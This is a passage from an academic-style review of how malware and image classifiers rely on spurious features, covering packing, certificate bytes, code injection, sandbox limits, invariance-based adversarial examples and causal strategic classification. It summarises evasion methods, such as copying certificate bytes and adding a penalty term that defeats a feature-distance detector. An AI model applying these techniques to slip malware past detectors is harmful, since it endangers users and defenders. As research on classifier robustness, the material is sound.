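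*Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (Dambra, Han and colleagues, 2023) found that malware families with more packed samples were no harder for a static classifier to detect. The study collected 100 samples from each of 670 families. Known packers or similar protection tools had processed 22% of the samples, and the correlation between a family's share of packed samples and detection accuracy was only 0.015. For packed files, the classifier relied more on raw byte sequences and less on program instructions, which fits the idea that packers leave some recognisable bytes untouched.

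The two studies are compatible because they address different questions. Dambra and colleagues tested whether common packers make malware harder to detect when similar files are in the training data. Their correlation compares malware families with one another, so it does not measure false alarms on harmless packed programs. A classifier that treated packing as a sign of malware could still do well on this test. Dambra and colleagues also warn that their tools may have missed custom packers and that new packers could specifically target static classifiers.

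### Certificates and empty space

Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, looked more closely at which correlations classifiers rely on when packing stops being useful. They used the real-world programs from the 2020 study to make six training mixes, each with 4,396 malicious programs, all packed, and about as many harmless ones. The share of harmless programs that were packed rose from none in the first mix to all in the last. For each mix, they trained a neural network five times and used TRUSTEE, which approximates a classifier with a small decision tree, to identify the features the network relied on. They then examined those features in the files.

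In the first mix, the leading feature was usually the string QQSV. These letters are the bytes, read as text, of four machine instructions that save values at the start of a function, a pattern that one family of compilers tends to produce. The string occurred in 3,018 unpacked harmless programs but in fewer than 400 packed malicious ones, because packing usually hid it.

Once the harmless class included packed programs, the classifier switched mostly to pieces of digital certificates, which software publishers attach to their programs to prove where they came from. In the fifth mix, one byte sequence from these certificates appeared in 2,889 of 4,396 harmless programs and only 155 malicious ones. Certificate sequences still dominated in the last mix, where every program was packed. A different learning algorithm, XGBoost, relied on the same kinds of features. Mohammed and Zhang estimate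 that at least 85% of the features that TRUSTEE marked as important were unrelated to malicious behaviour.

The classifier only checks whether a few bytes typical of certificates occur somewhere in the file. A valid signature is hard to fake, but the classifier doesn't verify it, so an attacker can just copy those bytes. Aghakhani and colleagues had earlier done something similar, adding byte sequences common in harmless programs to packed malware. This didn't affect what the malware did, and it produced versions that their classifier no longer detected.

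Mohammed and Zhang did not test such edits, and a small decision tree may describe a complex classifier imperfectly. The harmless and malicious programs in their last mix were not fully matched either. All were packed, but they came from the wild, where the two groups tend to use different packers and only some publishers sign their software. Properties such as the choice of packer or the presence of a signature could therefore still predict the label.

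Classifiers that read raw bytes instead of hand-made features have similar problems. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (2025) measured how much two such networks rely on the empty space that a compiler leaves in a program, and found that this reliance reduces the weight they give to the compiled code. The dataset was small and balanced, so the ranking of the two networks may not hold more widely. Still, balancing the number of harmless and malicious files did not stop the networks from relying on empty space, and an attacker can often write into that space without affecting the program.

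### Harmful code in an ordinary program

Most of these experiments start with malware and try to make it look harmless. Fleshman and colleagues also tried the opposite, with very different results. They first made up to ten random changes to each of 1,000 malicious files, such as renaming a section or appending bytes, without changing what the files did. By this measure, the learned classifiers were far more robust: only 3 files escaped the n-gram model and 20 escaped MalConv, while the worst commercial product missed 783.

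The researchers then used ROPInjector to insert malicious code into harmless programs. The tool finds fragments of the needed instructions already in the program and chains them together, adding new instructions only where necessary. The modified program works normally and runs the malicious code just before exiting. The tool succeeded on 13,560 programs.

| Detector | Flagged before injection | Flagged after injection |
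|---|---|---|
| n-gram model | 14.9% | 15.3% |
| MalConv | 17.6% | 18.8% |
| Antivirus product 3 | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Antivirus product 4 | 10.8% | 32.9% |

The infection changed the programs' correct label from benign to malicious, but the learned classifiers hardly reacted, even those that had resisted nearly every label-preserving edit. Almost all of their apparent detections were programs they had already flagged by mistake before the infection. One antivirus product flagged fewer programs after the infection than before.

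The files contained the information needed to detect the injection. Fleshman and colleagues trained a new n-gram model to distinguish injected programs from untouched ones, and it reached 97.6% accuracy. But the model learned to recognise the traces of one tool, and those traces might well be the same if someone used the tool to add a harmless function. The researchers caution that training on these examples may not help against other new attacks.

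Ordinary file-infecting viruses do something similar, though they aren't written to study classifiers. They typically append their code to a harmless program, so the infected file keeps much of its original content. In the data of Dambra and colleagues, four of the ten malware families that the static classifier detected worst were viruses. It caught 40% of samples from the Pioneer family and 52% from Sality. Across all virus families, a classifier based on observed behaviour scored 93.9%, compared with 88.5% for the static one.

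### What running the file can settle

Running a program exposes code hidden by packing, because the original code has to execute eventually. It also makes copied certificates and renamed sections irrelevant if the examiner judges only what the program does. But *Analysis of Machine Learning Approaches to Packing Detection* (2021) reports that most detection engines lack the resources to run the files they scan. Developers mainly use execution to analyse new malware and write signatures for it.

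VirusTotal analysed more than 680,000 new samples a day when Aghakhani and colleagues wrote their article. Dambra and colleagues ran each program in their sandbox for up to five minutes. If every sample ran for the full five minutes, one day's samples would keep about 2,400 virtual machines busy around the clock. Users also won't want to wait five minutes to open an attachment.

A short sandbox run may also miss malicious behavior, because malware can wait for instructions from a server that no longer exists or need a file that the test machine lacks. Dambra and colleagues excluded samples that did nothing, but in more than half of the malware families, an average of 77% of the remaining samples still lacked information about their use of files, processes, services and the Windows registry. The study's sandbox also could not handle 64-bit programs or installers that need someone to click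 through them.

Some programs behave differently because they detect the sandbox. Dambra and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which 40% to 80% of modern malware used at least one evasive technique. They filled their virtual machines with common applications and files to make them look like real office computers, and used a tool that counters common evasions. In a test on 1,000 evasive samples, the tool more than doubled the average running time, so hiding a sandbox better can make analysis even slower.

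These gaps help explain why behavioural features did not beat static ones overall. F1, a score that combines missed malware and false alarms, was 0.957 for the static classifier, 0.926 for the behavioural one, and 0.948 for a classifier using both kinds of features. The behavioural classifier did catch every sample in 465 of the 670 families, compared with 242 for the static one. On families absent from the training data, it caught 89.8% of samples, compared with 81.5% for the static classifier. But on another set of new malware without clear family names, the static classifier caught 94.3% and the behavioural one 80.5%. The advantage of observing behaviour seems to depend heavily on whether the malware carries out its malicious actions in the sandbox.

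A classifier trained on behaviour can also learn shortcuts, much as system-call monitors did. One of the most influential features in the behavioural classifier was the name of a temporary file that probably came from a self-extracting archive, and unpacking an archive isn't harmful. Registry changes that disable security features are closer to the harm. An execution-based check can be no more reliable than the rule that decides which recorded actions count as malicious.

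The same limits affect the search for conserved features, because it uses the sandbox to decide whether an attack still works. If a file stops misbehaving because it detects the sandbox, the procedure may wrongly mark the last deleted object as essential. Tong and colleagues reduced this risk by using 500 malicious PDFs that their sandbox detected reliably, which earlier researchers had selected from 10,980. EvadeML likewise keeps an evasive variant only when the sandbox confirms that it is still malicious. A score of 100% against EvadeML therefore does not count any working attacks that the sandbox missed.

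## 2018 onward: images whose class changes while the classifier's answer does not

A sandbox can check whether an edited PDF still carries out its attack, but the only way to check what an edited photograph shows is to ask people. That is slow and expensive, so researchers who attacked image classifiers usually avoided it. They allowed only changes so small that the picture would surely still show the same object, and they counted an attack as successful if the classifier's answer changed. Most of the field saw the danger as faint noise that changed a classifier's answer without changing the object shown, and the remedy as making classifiers insensitive to small changes.

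In the usual formulation, an attacker may add any change Δ of size at most ε to an image x with label y. The developer tries to minimise the share of images for which some permitted change makes the classifier's answer differ from y. One common measure of size is the number of pixels changed. Another is the largest change to any single pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so a limit of 0.3 lets the attacker alter every pixel by up to 0.3. Adversarial training, which works like the retraining of PDF scanners, trains the classifier to output y despite such changes. Certified defences prove that no permitted change can alter the answer.

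Both methods assume that y remains the right answer everywhere within the limit. Some researchers make this assumption part of the definition of an adversarial change. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), for example, excludes any change that alters the true label. A classifier that keeps its old answer after such a change is wrong, but the usual test records no error.

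### Ignoring what decides the class

Jacobsen and colleagues gave this error its own definition. Let o(x) be the true label and G(x) the network's output or its activity at an earlier layer. An altered image x* is an invariance-based adversarial example of x if o(x) ≠ o(x*) and G(x) = G(x*). This is the label-changing edit applied to images. Every classifier needs some invariance, because a dog is still a dog when it moves to the left of the picture. Invariance is excessive when the network also discards information that determines the class.

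To find out what a network ignores, the researchers built one that discards no information until its last step. It converts an image into an equally long list of numbers, and running it backwards recovers the image exactly. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the network uses 1,000 of these numbers as class scores and bases its answer only on them. The researchers combined the class scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from a second, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the class scores of the first. They could pair almost any content with any set of scores this way.

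The network's first choice was wrong on 29.5% of ImageNet test photographs, close to the 30.4% error rate of the widely used ResNet-18. A different search found the same failure in ResNet-152, which is not invertible, although its scores matched only approximately.

Jacobsen and colleagues traced the fault to the usual training objective, which rewards class scores that predict the label, whether or not they use all the evidence. A second classifier, trained only on the numbers the network had left out of its class scores, was more accurate than the network itself.

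They also planted a shortcut in MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. In each training image, the position of one extra pixel revealed the digit. A ResNet made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8% of test images that lacked the pixel, although the digits were intact. When the background texture revealed the digit in training but was random in the test, the error rate was 87.8%. A new training objective that penalises label information in the unused numbers reduced the invertible network's error from 57.1% to 34.7% on the pixel test and from 73.7% to 60.0% on the texture test. Both rates are still far above the 1% error of ordinary classifiers on MNIST.

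### Turning one digit into another

The images made by running the network backwards could differ from the originals by any amount. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an attack with no limit on the change can be trivial. If a classifier mistakes some unaltered 3 for an 8, that 3 already counts as an altered version of any 8. They therefore required the altered image to stay within ε of the original, where defences are supposed to keep the classifier's answer constant. They also excluded images that people cannot read as any digit.

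Their program for changing as few pixels as possible works as follows:

1. Take a test image, such as an 8, and collect the training images of all other digits.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize those images within limits that should not change the digit, and choose the one that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. Suppose it is a 3.
3. Group the differing pixels into regions and apply different combinations of regions to the 8. Erasing part of its left side may be enough, while a difference at the bottom of the 3 may be unnecessary.
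4. Score the candidates with a network that has learned what each digit looks like, to find a small change that produces a convincing 3.

Successful changes affected about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. A second version of the program shifts each pixel's brightness towards the chosen target by at most 0.3 or 0.4. Neither version uses the classifier under attack, so the researchers could test every classifier on the same images and pay for human labels only once.

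Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw it chose the same new digit. The pixel-count attack succeeded on 55 of 100 images, and the brightness attack succeeded on 21 at the 0.3 limit and 37 at the 0.4 limit. These figures understate what the limits allow, because one of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand at the 0.4 limit and changed the label of 88% of them.

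The researchers then measured how often each classifier's answer matched the new human label. The table covers only images that people now read as a different digit, except in the second column, which gives accuracy against ordinary small-change attacks.

| Classifier | Accuracy under ordinary attack, limit 0.3 | Matches new label, brightness limit 0.3 | Matches new label, brightness limit 0.4 | Matches new label, few pixels changed |
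|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 51% | 80% |
| Adversarially trained, limit 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 8% | 47% |

Binary-ABS turns every pixel black or white before it classifies an image, which removes most small changes in brightness. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows that this step can also remove the difference between two digits. In its example, people read one image as a 1 and the other as a 4, but the two images become identical after the conversion.

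The undefended network also failed on most of the images at the 0.3 limit, so excessive invariance does not come only from defences. The scores are lower at 0.3 than at 0.4 because a smaller distortion that still changes the human label is less likely to change the classifier's answer. The samples are also small. Only 21 images met the 70% standard at the 0.3 limit, so a single image can shift a percentage by several points.

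A second experiment better isolates the effect of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues trained the same kind of network against attacks with limits from 0 to 0.4. As the limit rose, the networks matched the new human labels less often, and even training with a limit below 0.1 did some harm. The harm also extended to changes larger than the training limit. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6% accuracy against ordinary attacks of size 0.3, yet on digits altered by that much, it matched the new human labels less often than an undefended network did.

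The certified classifier had a proof that, for 87% of test images, no brightness change of up to 0.4 could alter its correct answer. On the 100 images that the program had altered within that limit, the classifier's answer matched the original label 96 times and the new human label 63 times. Since it kept the old answer on all but four images, nearly all of those 63 matches must be images whose label the program had failed to change. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it matched the human labels 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed only that the classifier would keep its answer, which became wrong when an alteration changed the digit people saw.

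### Why too wide a radius forces errors

A simplified version of Tramèr and colleagues' mathematical example shows where the errors come from. Each input has two numbers, and the sign of the first alone determines the true class. In the data, the first number is always 0.5 or −0.5. The second is 1 or −1 and has the same sign as the first in about 95% of cases. An attacker may change each number by up to ε.

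Take the input (0.5, 1), whose class is positive. If ε is 0.99, the attacker can reach (−0.1, 1), whose class is negative, so a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere within ε must be wrong at one of the two points. If ε is 0.4, this problem disappears because the region contains only positive inputs. But a classifier could pass every test at 0.4 and still misclassify (0.5, −1), which is also positive but lies far outside the region.

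The general result assumes that the distance measure is misaligned with the oracle, meaning that some input of the same class as x lies farther from x than some input of another class. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives x another class. If a developer trains a classifier to be robust within a radius no larger than ε*, it may still give a different answer after a larger change that preserves the class. If the radius exceeds ε* and the classifier gives the same answer everywhere within it, the classifier must miss a change of class. Watermarks meant to survive rewording face a similar trade-off.

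Only the second half of this result makes an error unavoidable. A perfect classifier is still possible, since one that used only the first number would make neither mistake, but low error at one fixed radius does not guarantee protection against both. A perfectly aligned distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as the classification task itself, because a developer who had one could store one labelled example per class and give every new input the label of the nearest example.

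In this example, with ε at 0.99, an attacker can flip the sign of the first number on every input, so a rule that uses it scores zero in the robust test. The attacker cannot flip the sign of the second number, so a rule that uses only that number scores about 95%. Training against large changes therefore favours the second number, which is only correlated with the class, over the first, which defines it.

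Tramèr and colleagues call such features overly robust. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels correlates with the digit 8, and brightness changes of up to 0.4 do not remove that correlation. It is presumably very weak outside a collection of centred, straightened digits. The definition of a robustly useful feature therefore has a gap, since it requires a feature to keep predicting the original label under every permitted change. If some of those changes alter the true label, a feature can meet the definition because it does not respond to them.

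Varying the overly robust features during training should make them less useful to a classifier. Training on digits with slight rotations, shifts and changes in brightness produced classifiers that agreed with people more often on altered digits, but those trained against large brightness changes still did worse than an undefended network.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

If ordinary training also produces classifiers that use the wrong features, it may be because those features help predict the correct class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by building a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and assigned each class the label of a different one. If dogs were assigned the label "cat", for example, they altered each dog photograph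 until an existing classifier classified it as a cat, then stored it with that label. The changes were so slight that a person would still see a dog.

They trained a new classifier from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It scored 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training. Its correct answers must come from the faint patterns that the alterations had added, and those patterns must also occur in unaltered photographs of cats. A classifier that learned from visible features would call dogs cats and score close to zero, because everything that looks like a dog in the new training set has the label "cat".

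The researchers repeated the experiment with a random wrong label for each image, and accuracy rose to 63.3% because the visible features no longer pointed consistently to a wrong class. This result is weaker evidence, however, since the alterations may have added a little visible information about the assigned class.

Correlational features can therefore carry real information about the label that holds in new data from the same source. Collecting more such data would not remove the correlation, because it is not an accident of a small sample.

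Some adversarial examples may not exploit such a pattern. The researchers had allowed for other causes, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) gives evidence of one. It took two groups of attacked images and applied random changes of the kind used in training, such as those that make a classifier less sensitive to an object's position. The classifier still gave the attacker's label to about 95% of the images from a standard attack. It returned to the correct label for about 86% of the images chosen because the attack did not carry over to other networks, which suggests that many of these attacks did not work by altering predictive features.

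### Training on altered digits

An obvious remedy for excessive invariance is to train on altered digits with their new labels. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried this in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, using 500 digits from Tramèr and colleagues' program. They found that the supplied labels were unreliable because they came from the starting images, so they are wrong whenever an alteration succeeds. Labeling every image as the intended new digit would also produce errors, since the program often fails to change the digit. The researchers instead had ten people label the 500 images and used the most common answer. They do not report how often the automatic labels were wrong, but the labels' effect on training was severe.

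| Training | Unaltered digits | Ordinary small-change attacks | Digits altered by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary, then altered digits with automatic labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Ordinary, then altered digits with human labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Small-change attacks | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Small-change attacks, then altered digits with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
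| Small-change attacks and altered digits together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on the two kinds of example one after the other undid much of the earlier protection, cutting accuracy under small-change attacks from 88.9% to 52.1%. Using both kinds in every round of training worked better, but ordinary training still did best on the altered digits, and training on small-change attacks alone did best against those attacks. The combined method performs best overall if altered digits make up between 43% and 90% of the attacks the classifier will meet, but a developer can seldom know that share.

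Rauter and colleagues used one small network, and its accuracy fluctuated considerably during training. The need for human labels is harder to overcome, because adversarial training generates new examples in every round, and a developer cannot do that if people must label each one.

### Photographs and large changes

Most of this evidence comes from handwritten digits, which Tramèr and colleagues chose because MNIST was the only image task on which defences had achieved strong robustness. They also showed the same misalignment in photographs by replacing a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, then adding random noise of the same size to the original. The noise was invisible, but because the two changes were the same size, a classifier with one fixed robustness radius has to treat them alike.

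Later work found the problem in ordinary robustness tests. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that after standard attacks, the original labels of about 10% of CIFAR-10 test images no longer matched what people saw. In some of these images, the attack had added features of a bird, deer or dog. The tests would still count the original label as correct. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) describes a search that changes one photograph until it looks almost identical to another, while the network's output stays at its original level.

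*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) removes the upper limit on how much an image may change and sets a minimum instead. The attack adjusts an image to keep the classifier confident in its original answer, and moves the image further from the original whenever the two become too similar. On CIFAR-10, the attack turned recognisable objects into coloured noise, and the classifier kept its original answer in every case with almost complete confidence.

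At the largest distance, people recognised 8% of the altered images, compared with 85% of the originals, and answered "cannot tell" 83% of the time. Five people took part, and they made only 12 judgements at that distance. These images lose their class without gaining a new one, so Tramèr and colleagues' definition would exclude them. They still show that an unchanged, confident answer is weak evidence that the object is present.

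Borji then tested detectors meant to catch unusual inputs. Those that rely on the classifier's confidence flagged none of the altered images. Another detector measures how far an image's internal features lie from those typical of the training data, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. When set to flag 5% of ordinary images, it flagged all of the altered ones.

The detector stopped working once the attacker allowed for it. Borji added a small penalty for feature distance to the attack, which then minimised

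classification loss + λ × feature distance.

With λ at 0.001, detection fell from 100% to 0%, while the attack still succeeded every time and the images were just as far from the originals. A detector fitted to different data failed in the same way, so the attacker only needed to know that a detector of this kind was in use. Feature distance had been an excellent cue for images whose maker ignored it, but the attack did not require that distance to be large.

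Adversarial training did not help either. A network with 45% accuracy under ordinary small-change attacks kept its original answer on all of the heavily altered images. But the attacker needs detailed access to the classifier. When Borji tested images made for one ImageNet network on another, the second gave the original label for only about 10% of them, and for almost none when the changes were larger.

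## 2019 onward: the causal account of which features survive manipulation

Borji's feature-distance detector failed as soon as an attack took that distance into account, and a developer could not have foreseen this from ordinary training data. Whether a feature stays reliable depends on what happens when somebody changes it on purpose. Theories of causation deal directly with the effects of such changes, and researchers have applied them to classifiers whose subjects have a reason to change their own features. Most of this work is about loans, hiring and school admissions, so its results need some adapting before they apply to malware.

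### Causes, effects and hidden common causes

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Take ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key. If the label is whether the program locks users out of their files, a simplified graph looks like this:

packing ← criminal author → encryption routine → locked files → ransom note

The encryption routine is a cause of the label, and the ransom note is an effect of the label. Packing is neither, but it predicts the label because criminal authors tend both to pack their programs and to write such routines. The author is therefore a common cause of packing and the label, and is hidden because the scanner's only input is the file.

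All three features might predict the label equally well in ordinary data, but they differ under an intervention. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged.

| Intervention | Effect on the label |
|---|---|
| Remove the encryption routine | The files stay accessible |
| Delete the ransom note | None, the files are still locked |
| Unpack the program | None, the files are still locked |

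Observational data alone is often not enough to determine the causal graph. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe fairly well. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might affect both. Any joint distribution of the two numbers that fits one of these graphs fits all three, so more data of the same kind would not show which graph is correct. With three or more variables, patterns of statistical independence can reveal some of the arrows, but often not all.

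### Gaming and improvement

Strategic classification is the study of people who know how a classifier works and change their features to get a better result. In the usual model, a person with features x chooses the action a that maximises

f(x + a) − c(a; x),

where f is the classifier's output and c is the cost of the action. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, point out that the standard theory assumes true labels stay fixed while the features move. This is a good description of a spammer who rewords a message. It is a poor description of a loan applicant who pays off old debts and becomes more likely to repay the next one.

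Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use a causal graph to distinguish improvement from gaming. In their example, a software company screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, and applicants who hear of this start to contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the company gets better applicants, which is improvement. If instead skilled engineers simply tend to contribute, the extra contributions are gaming, because they change only the company's prediction.

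Miller and colleagues define I(f) as the average true label after everyone has responded to the classifier f, minus the average before. They say the classifier encourages improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise.

A classifier can encourage improvement without using causal features. Suppose x causes y, y causes z, and the classifier rewards only z. In an exam, for example, studying (x) produces knowledge (y), which raises the score (z). If raising x and z together takes less effort than changing z alone, people will raise both, and y will rise too. Students will therefore study when studying is easier than cheating. Predicting how people will respond requires knowing both the causal graph and how much effort each change takes.

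### Good incentives require causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues prove that designing classifiers that encourage improvement is at least as hard as finding the direction of the arrows in a causal graph. In their proof, they imagine a procedure that always finds such a classifier if one exists and otherwise reports failure. They then consider a case where we know that A and B are directly linked, but not which one causes the other.

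1. Treat B as the label. Choose costs so that people can change A for free but would never find it worthwhile to change anything else.
2. Ask the procedure for a classifier that raises B on average.
3. If A causes B, a suitable classifier exists, because it can reward each person for moving A to a value that raises B. The procedure has to return a classifier.
4. If B causes A, no change to A has any effect on B, so the procedure has to report failure.

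Each request determines the direction of one arrow, so one request per link is enough to determine the whole graph. The proof assumes that, for every arrow, some change to the cause raises the average of the effect. This holds for many common models but not all. For example, if Y is X multiplied by independent noise that averages zero, X influences Y, but no choice of X raises Y on average.

Observational data generally can't determine the direction of causal arrows, so they can't be enough for designing good incentives. Miller and colleagues add that this is not a hardness result in the usual sense, since a designer who can run experiments or already knows the mechanism may find the problem easy.

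The theorem is about incentives to improve, which security teams seldom try to create for malware authors. But a security team needs to know which features an attacker can change while keeping the harm. That is also a question about interventions, and the team generally can't answer it from a labelled collection of files.

### Why a causal predictor should be harder to fool

Schölkopf and colleagues argue that causal relations are more stable than other correlations, using weather stations in Austria and Switzerland as an example. The two countries have different mixes of altitudes, so the overall distribution of altitude and temperature differs. The temperature to expect at a given altitude should be much the same in both, because the same physics produces it. Predicting altitude from temperature doesn't transfer as well, because it depends on how many stations each country has at each height.

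They extend this argument to attacks. An attack is an intervention on the input, and a causal mechanism by definition keeps working under every intervention the model allows. A predictor that closely approximates the mechanism should therefore be harder to fool. They apply the same reasoning to credit scores. Paying off a debt probably makes someone more likely to repay a loan, but moving to a richer neighbourhood probably doesn't. A score that uses only causal features should therefore be more robust to applicants who adapt.

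The argument about attacks has two limits. Schölkopf and colleagues concede that an attacker may still exploit errors in the learned approximation of the mechanism. They also present the argument for cases where the input causes the label, and whether it does depends on how the label was produced. If someone tells a writer which digit to draw, the label causes the image, and changing the image afterwards doesn't change the instruction. If people label finished images, the image causes the label. If the writer chooses a digit and then both draws it and records it, the image and label share a common cause.

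For the first of these cases, they suggest analysis by synthesis, which models how each class produces its images and chooses the class that best explains the input. They cite work in which this approach resisted attacks. Binary-ABS also models the causal direction in this way, but Tramèr and colleagues still found it excessively invariant.

Malware can fit more than one of these descriptions. If the label means "written by a criminal", the file is an effect of the author's purpose, much like the drawn digit. If the label means "locks the user's files when run", the file's contents and the machine that runs them together cause the label. The second definition matters to a victim, and it puts malware detection in the setting where the argument is strongest. But the file does harm by running, so a predictor that closely approximated this mechanism would have to work out what the code does,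 which takes far more than checking for strings or section sizes.

### Two guarantees from 2026

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, formalize the intuition as theorems. In their running example, income influences whether an applicant repays a loan. Education doesn't influence repayment but does predict it, because socioeconomic status, which the bank can't observe, affects both. A causal classifier therefore uses income but not education.

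The first theorem gives conditions under which some causal classifier makes no errors once people have adapted. The same work illustrates this with an example in which income x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the hidden status u is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An applicant repays if x + 0.5u is at least 0. Nobody with x below −0.5 repays, everybody with x above 0 does, and in between the outcome depends on u. The bank approves applicants with x of at least 0.

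At first this rule wrongly rejects 12.5% of applicants, those in the middle range with u = 1. If everyone is willing to raise x by up to 0.5 to get a loan, everyone in the middle range moves up to 0, where they repay whatever their hidden status, and the bank approves them. The bank still correctly rejects applicants who can't reach 0. The error rate falls to zero and stays there if people become willing to make larger changes. A classifier that also rewarded education would let some applicants put effort into a feature that doesn't help them repay.

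The general theorem needs several assumptions:

- The causal features and the hidden cause fully determine the outcome.
- The score behind the outcome is continuous in the causal features and never falls as they move in the favourable direction, which is the same for every hidden state.
- A limited change to the causal features can make up for any hidden disadvantage, and people are willing to make a change of that size.
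- The cost of a change is its distance, by a standard measure.

The second theorem drops the requirement that the features and the hidden cause fully determine the outcome. It concerns log loss, a penalty that grows without limit as a classifier becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose a developer trains the best possible causal classifier on data from before anyone adapted. Its average loss afterwards is at most

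H(U) + H(Y | X),

where H(U) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the hidden cause and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when all observed features are known. A classifier that also uses spurious features has no such limit, because adaptation can change what those features mean by any amount. The bound assumes that the family of classifiers includes the true probability of the outcome given the causal features, and that adaptation changes neither the hidden cause nor the mechanism. Horowitz and Rosenfeld show that the stability behind this result also requires the causal features to be independent of the hidden causes. The graph used by Góis and colleagues has that independence built in.

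The bound can be too loose to be useful. A classifier that always gives a probability of 50% has a loss of exactly one bit per case, however the data change. If the hidden cause is a fair coin toss, H(U) alone is one bit, so the theorem guarantees nothing better than this classifier achieves. The bound is informative only when H(U) and the remaining uncertainty are both small.

In simulations, a classifier that used the spurious feature did much worse than the causal one when that feature was easy to change. When the causal feature was easy to change instead, the causal classifier did slightly worse because it ignored useful information. The researchers tested the theory only on synthetic data and on a credit dataset for which they simulated the hidden cause and the repayments. They explain that nobody can observe how real applicants would have behaved after a change they never made.

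Even a correct list of causal features may not be enough. Horowitz and Rosenfeld simulated responses to a spam filter in which one causal feature helped up to a point and did harm beyond it. This relationship did not change, but the original training data didn't cover values past that point. A method that allowed for strategic behaviour but assumed that labels would stay fixed had an expected accuracy of 91.2% and an actual accuracy of 84.0%, because it gave people an incentive to move past that point. A method that also learned how features affect labels, and kept learning from the changed data, reached 92.4%.

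### When the one adapting is an attacker

The zero-error result depends on applicants really becoming good borrowers. A ransomware author could also pass the scanner by making the program harmless, but would gain nothing, because the author wants a program that is both harmful and accepted.

Part of the theorem still applies. The bank in the example approves only people who will repay regardless of their hidden status, so every approval is correct even if nobody adapts. The equivalent scanner would accept only programs that are harmless regardless of what it can't observe. If it can detect an encryption routine but not who will hold the key, it has to reject backup programs along with ransomware, even though backup programs give the key to the user.

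In the theorem, those false alarms disappear because honest applicants adapt. Honest software companies might do the same, for example by leaving encryption to an operating system service that always gives the user a key. The guarantee would then be a plausible model for a strict platform whose developers are willing to follow its rules, but it doesn't help a scanner that has to judge existing software.

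The entropy bound fails for a different reason. An attacker can choose the hidden cause. Suppose 5% of the programs with encryption routines in the training data withhold the key from the user. The best classifier that sees only the routine gives each such program a 5% probability of being harmful. The uncertainty about who holds the key and the uncertainty about the label are each about 0.29 bits, so the bound is about 0.57 bits. If attackers then supply nearly all such programs and always withhold the key, the average loss approaches 4.3 bits. The classifier used a causal feature throughout, but the attackers made a label-changing edit through another cause that it could not see.

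Horowitz and Rosenfeld's results for features that don't cause the label are closer to ordinary malware detection, where the true label stays fixed while the features change. If the developer knows the original distribution and exactly how everyone will respond to the classifier, they can compute the best classifier for the resulting distribution. That classifier may still make many errors if harmful and harmless inputs end up with the same features. An attacker also has no reason to respond as the developer predicts.

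### Causal features and necessary features

Many features that security tools use are effects of the harm, such as a ransom note, a burst of traffic as stolen data leave a network, or the registry changes that a sandbox records. An attacker may be able to hide an effect without reducing the harm. But some effects are hard to avoid, so it is unclear whether a reliable feature must be a cause of the harm or only necessary for it.

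A feature that causes the harm isn't always necessary to the attack, and some necessary features don't cause the harm. Removing the encryption routine from one ransomware program saves the files, so the routine is a cause. But it isn't necessary, because another program can lock the files with the operating system's own encryption tools. The ransom demand doesn't help lock the files, since it comes afterward, but an extortionist can't expect payment without it. A saboteur who only wants to destroy data can omit it. Whether a feature is necessary therefore depends on what the attacker wants and which other methods are available.

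To avoid missing attacks, a detector needs necessary features, meaning those found in every program that achieves the attacker's goal. If the detector measures such a feature correctly, no attack can escape by dropping it. Research on conserved features in PDF malware is a practical attempt to find necessary features. These features can be causes or effects, but an effect may appear too late, as when a monitor waits for the ransom note and detects the attack after the files are locked.

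A detector that relies only on necessary features can still raise false alarms. It also can't detect an edit that changes the label by adding a missing cause to an input that already has every feature the detector checks. To avoid both errors, the detector needs the complete set of causes, which here includes both the encryption and who holds the key, because two programs that agree on all the causes of the label have the same label. This is a stronger requirement than using only necessary features or only causal ones.

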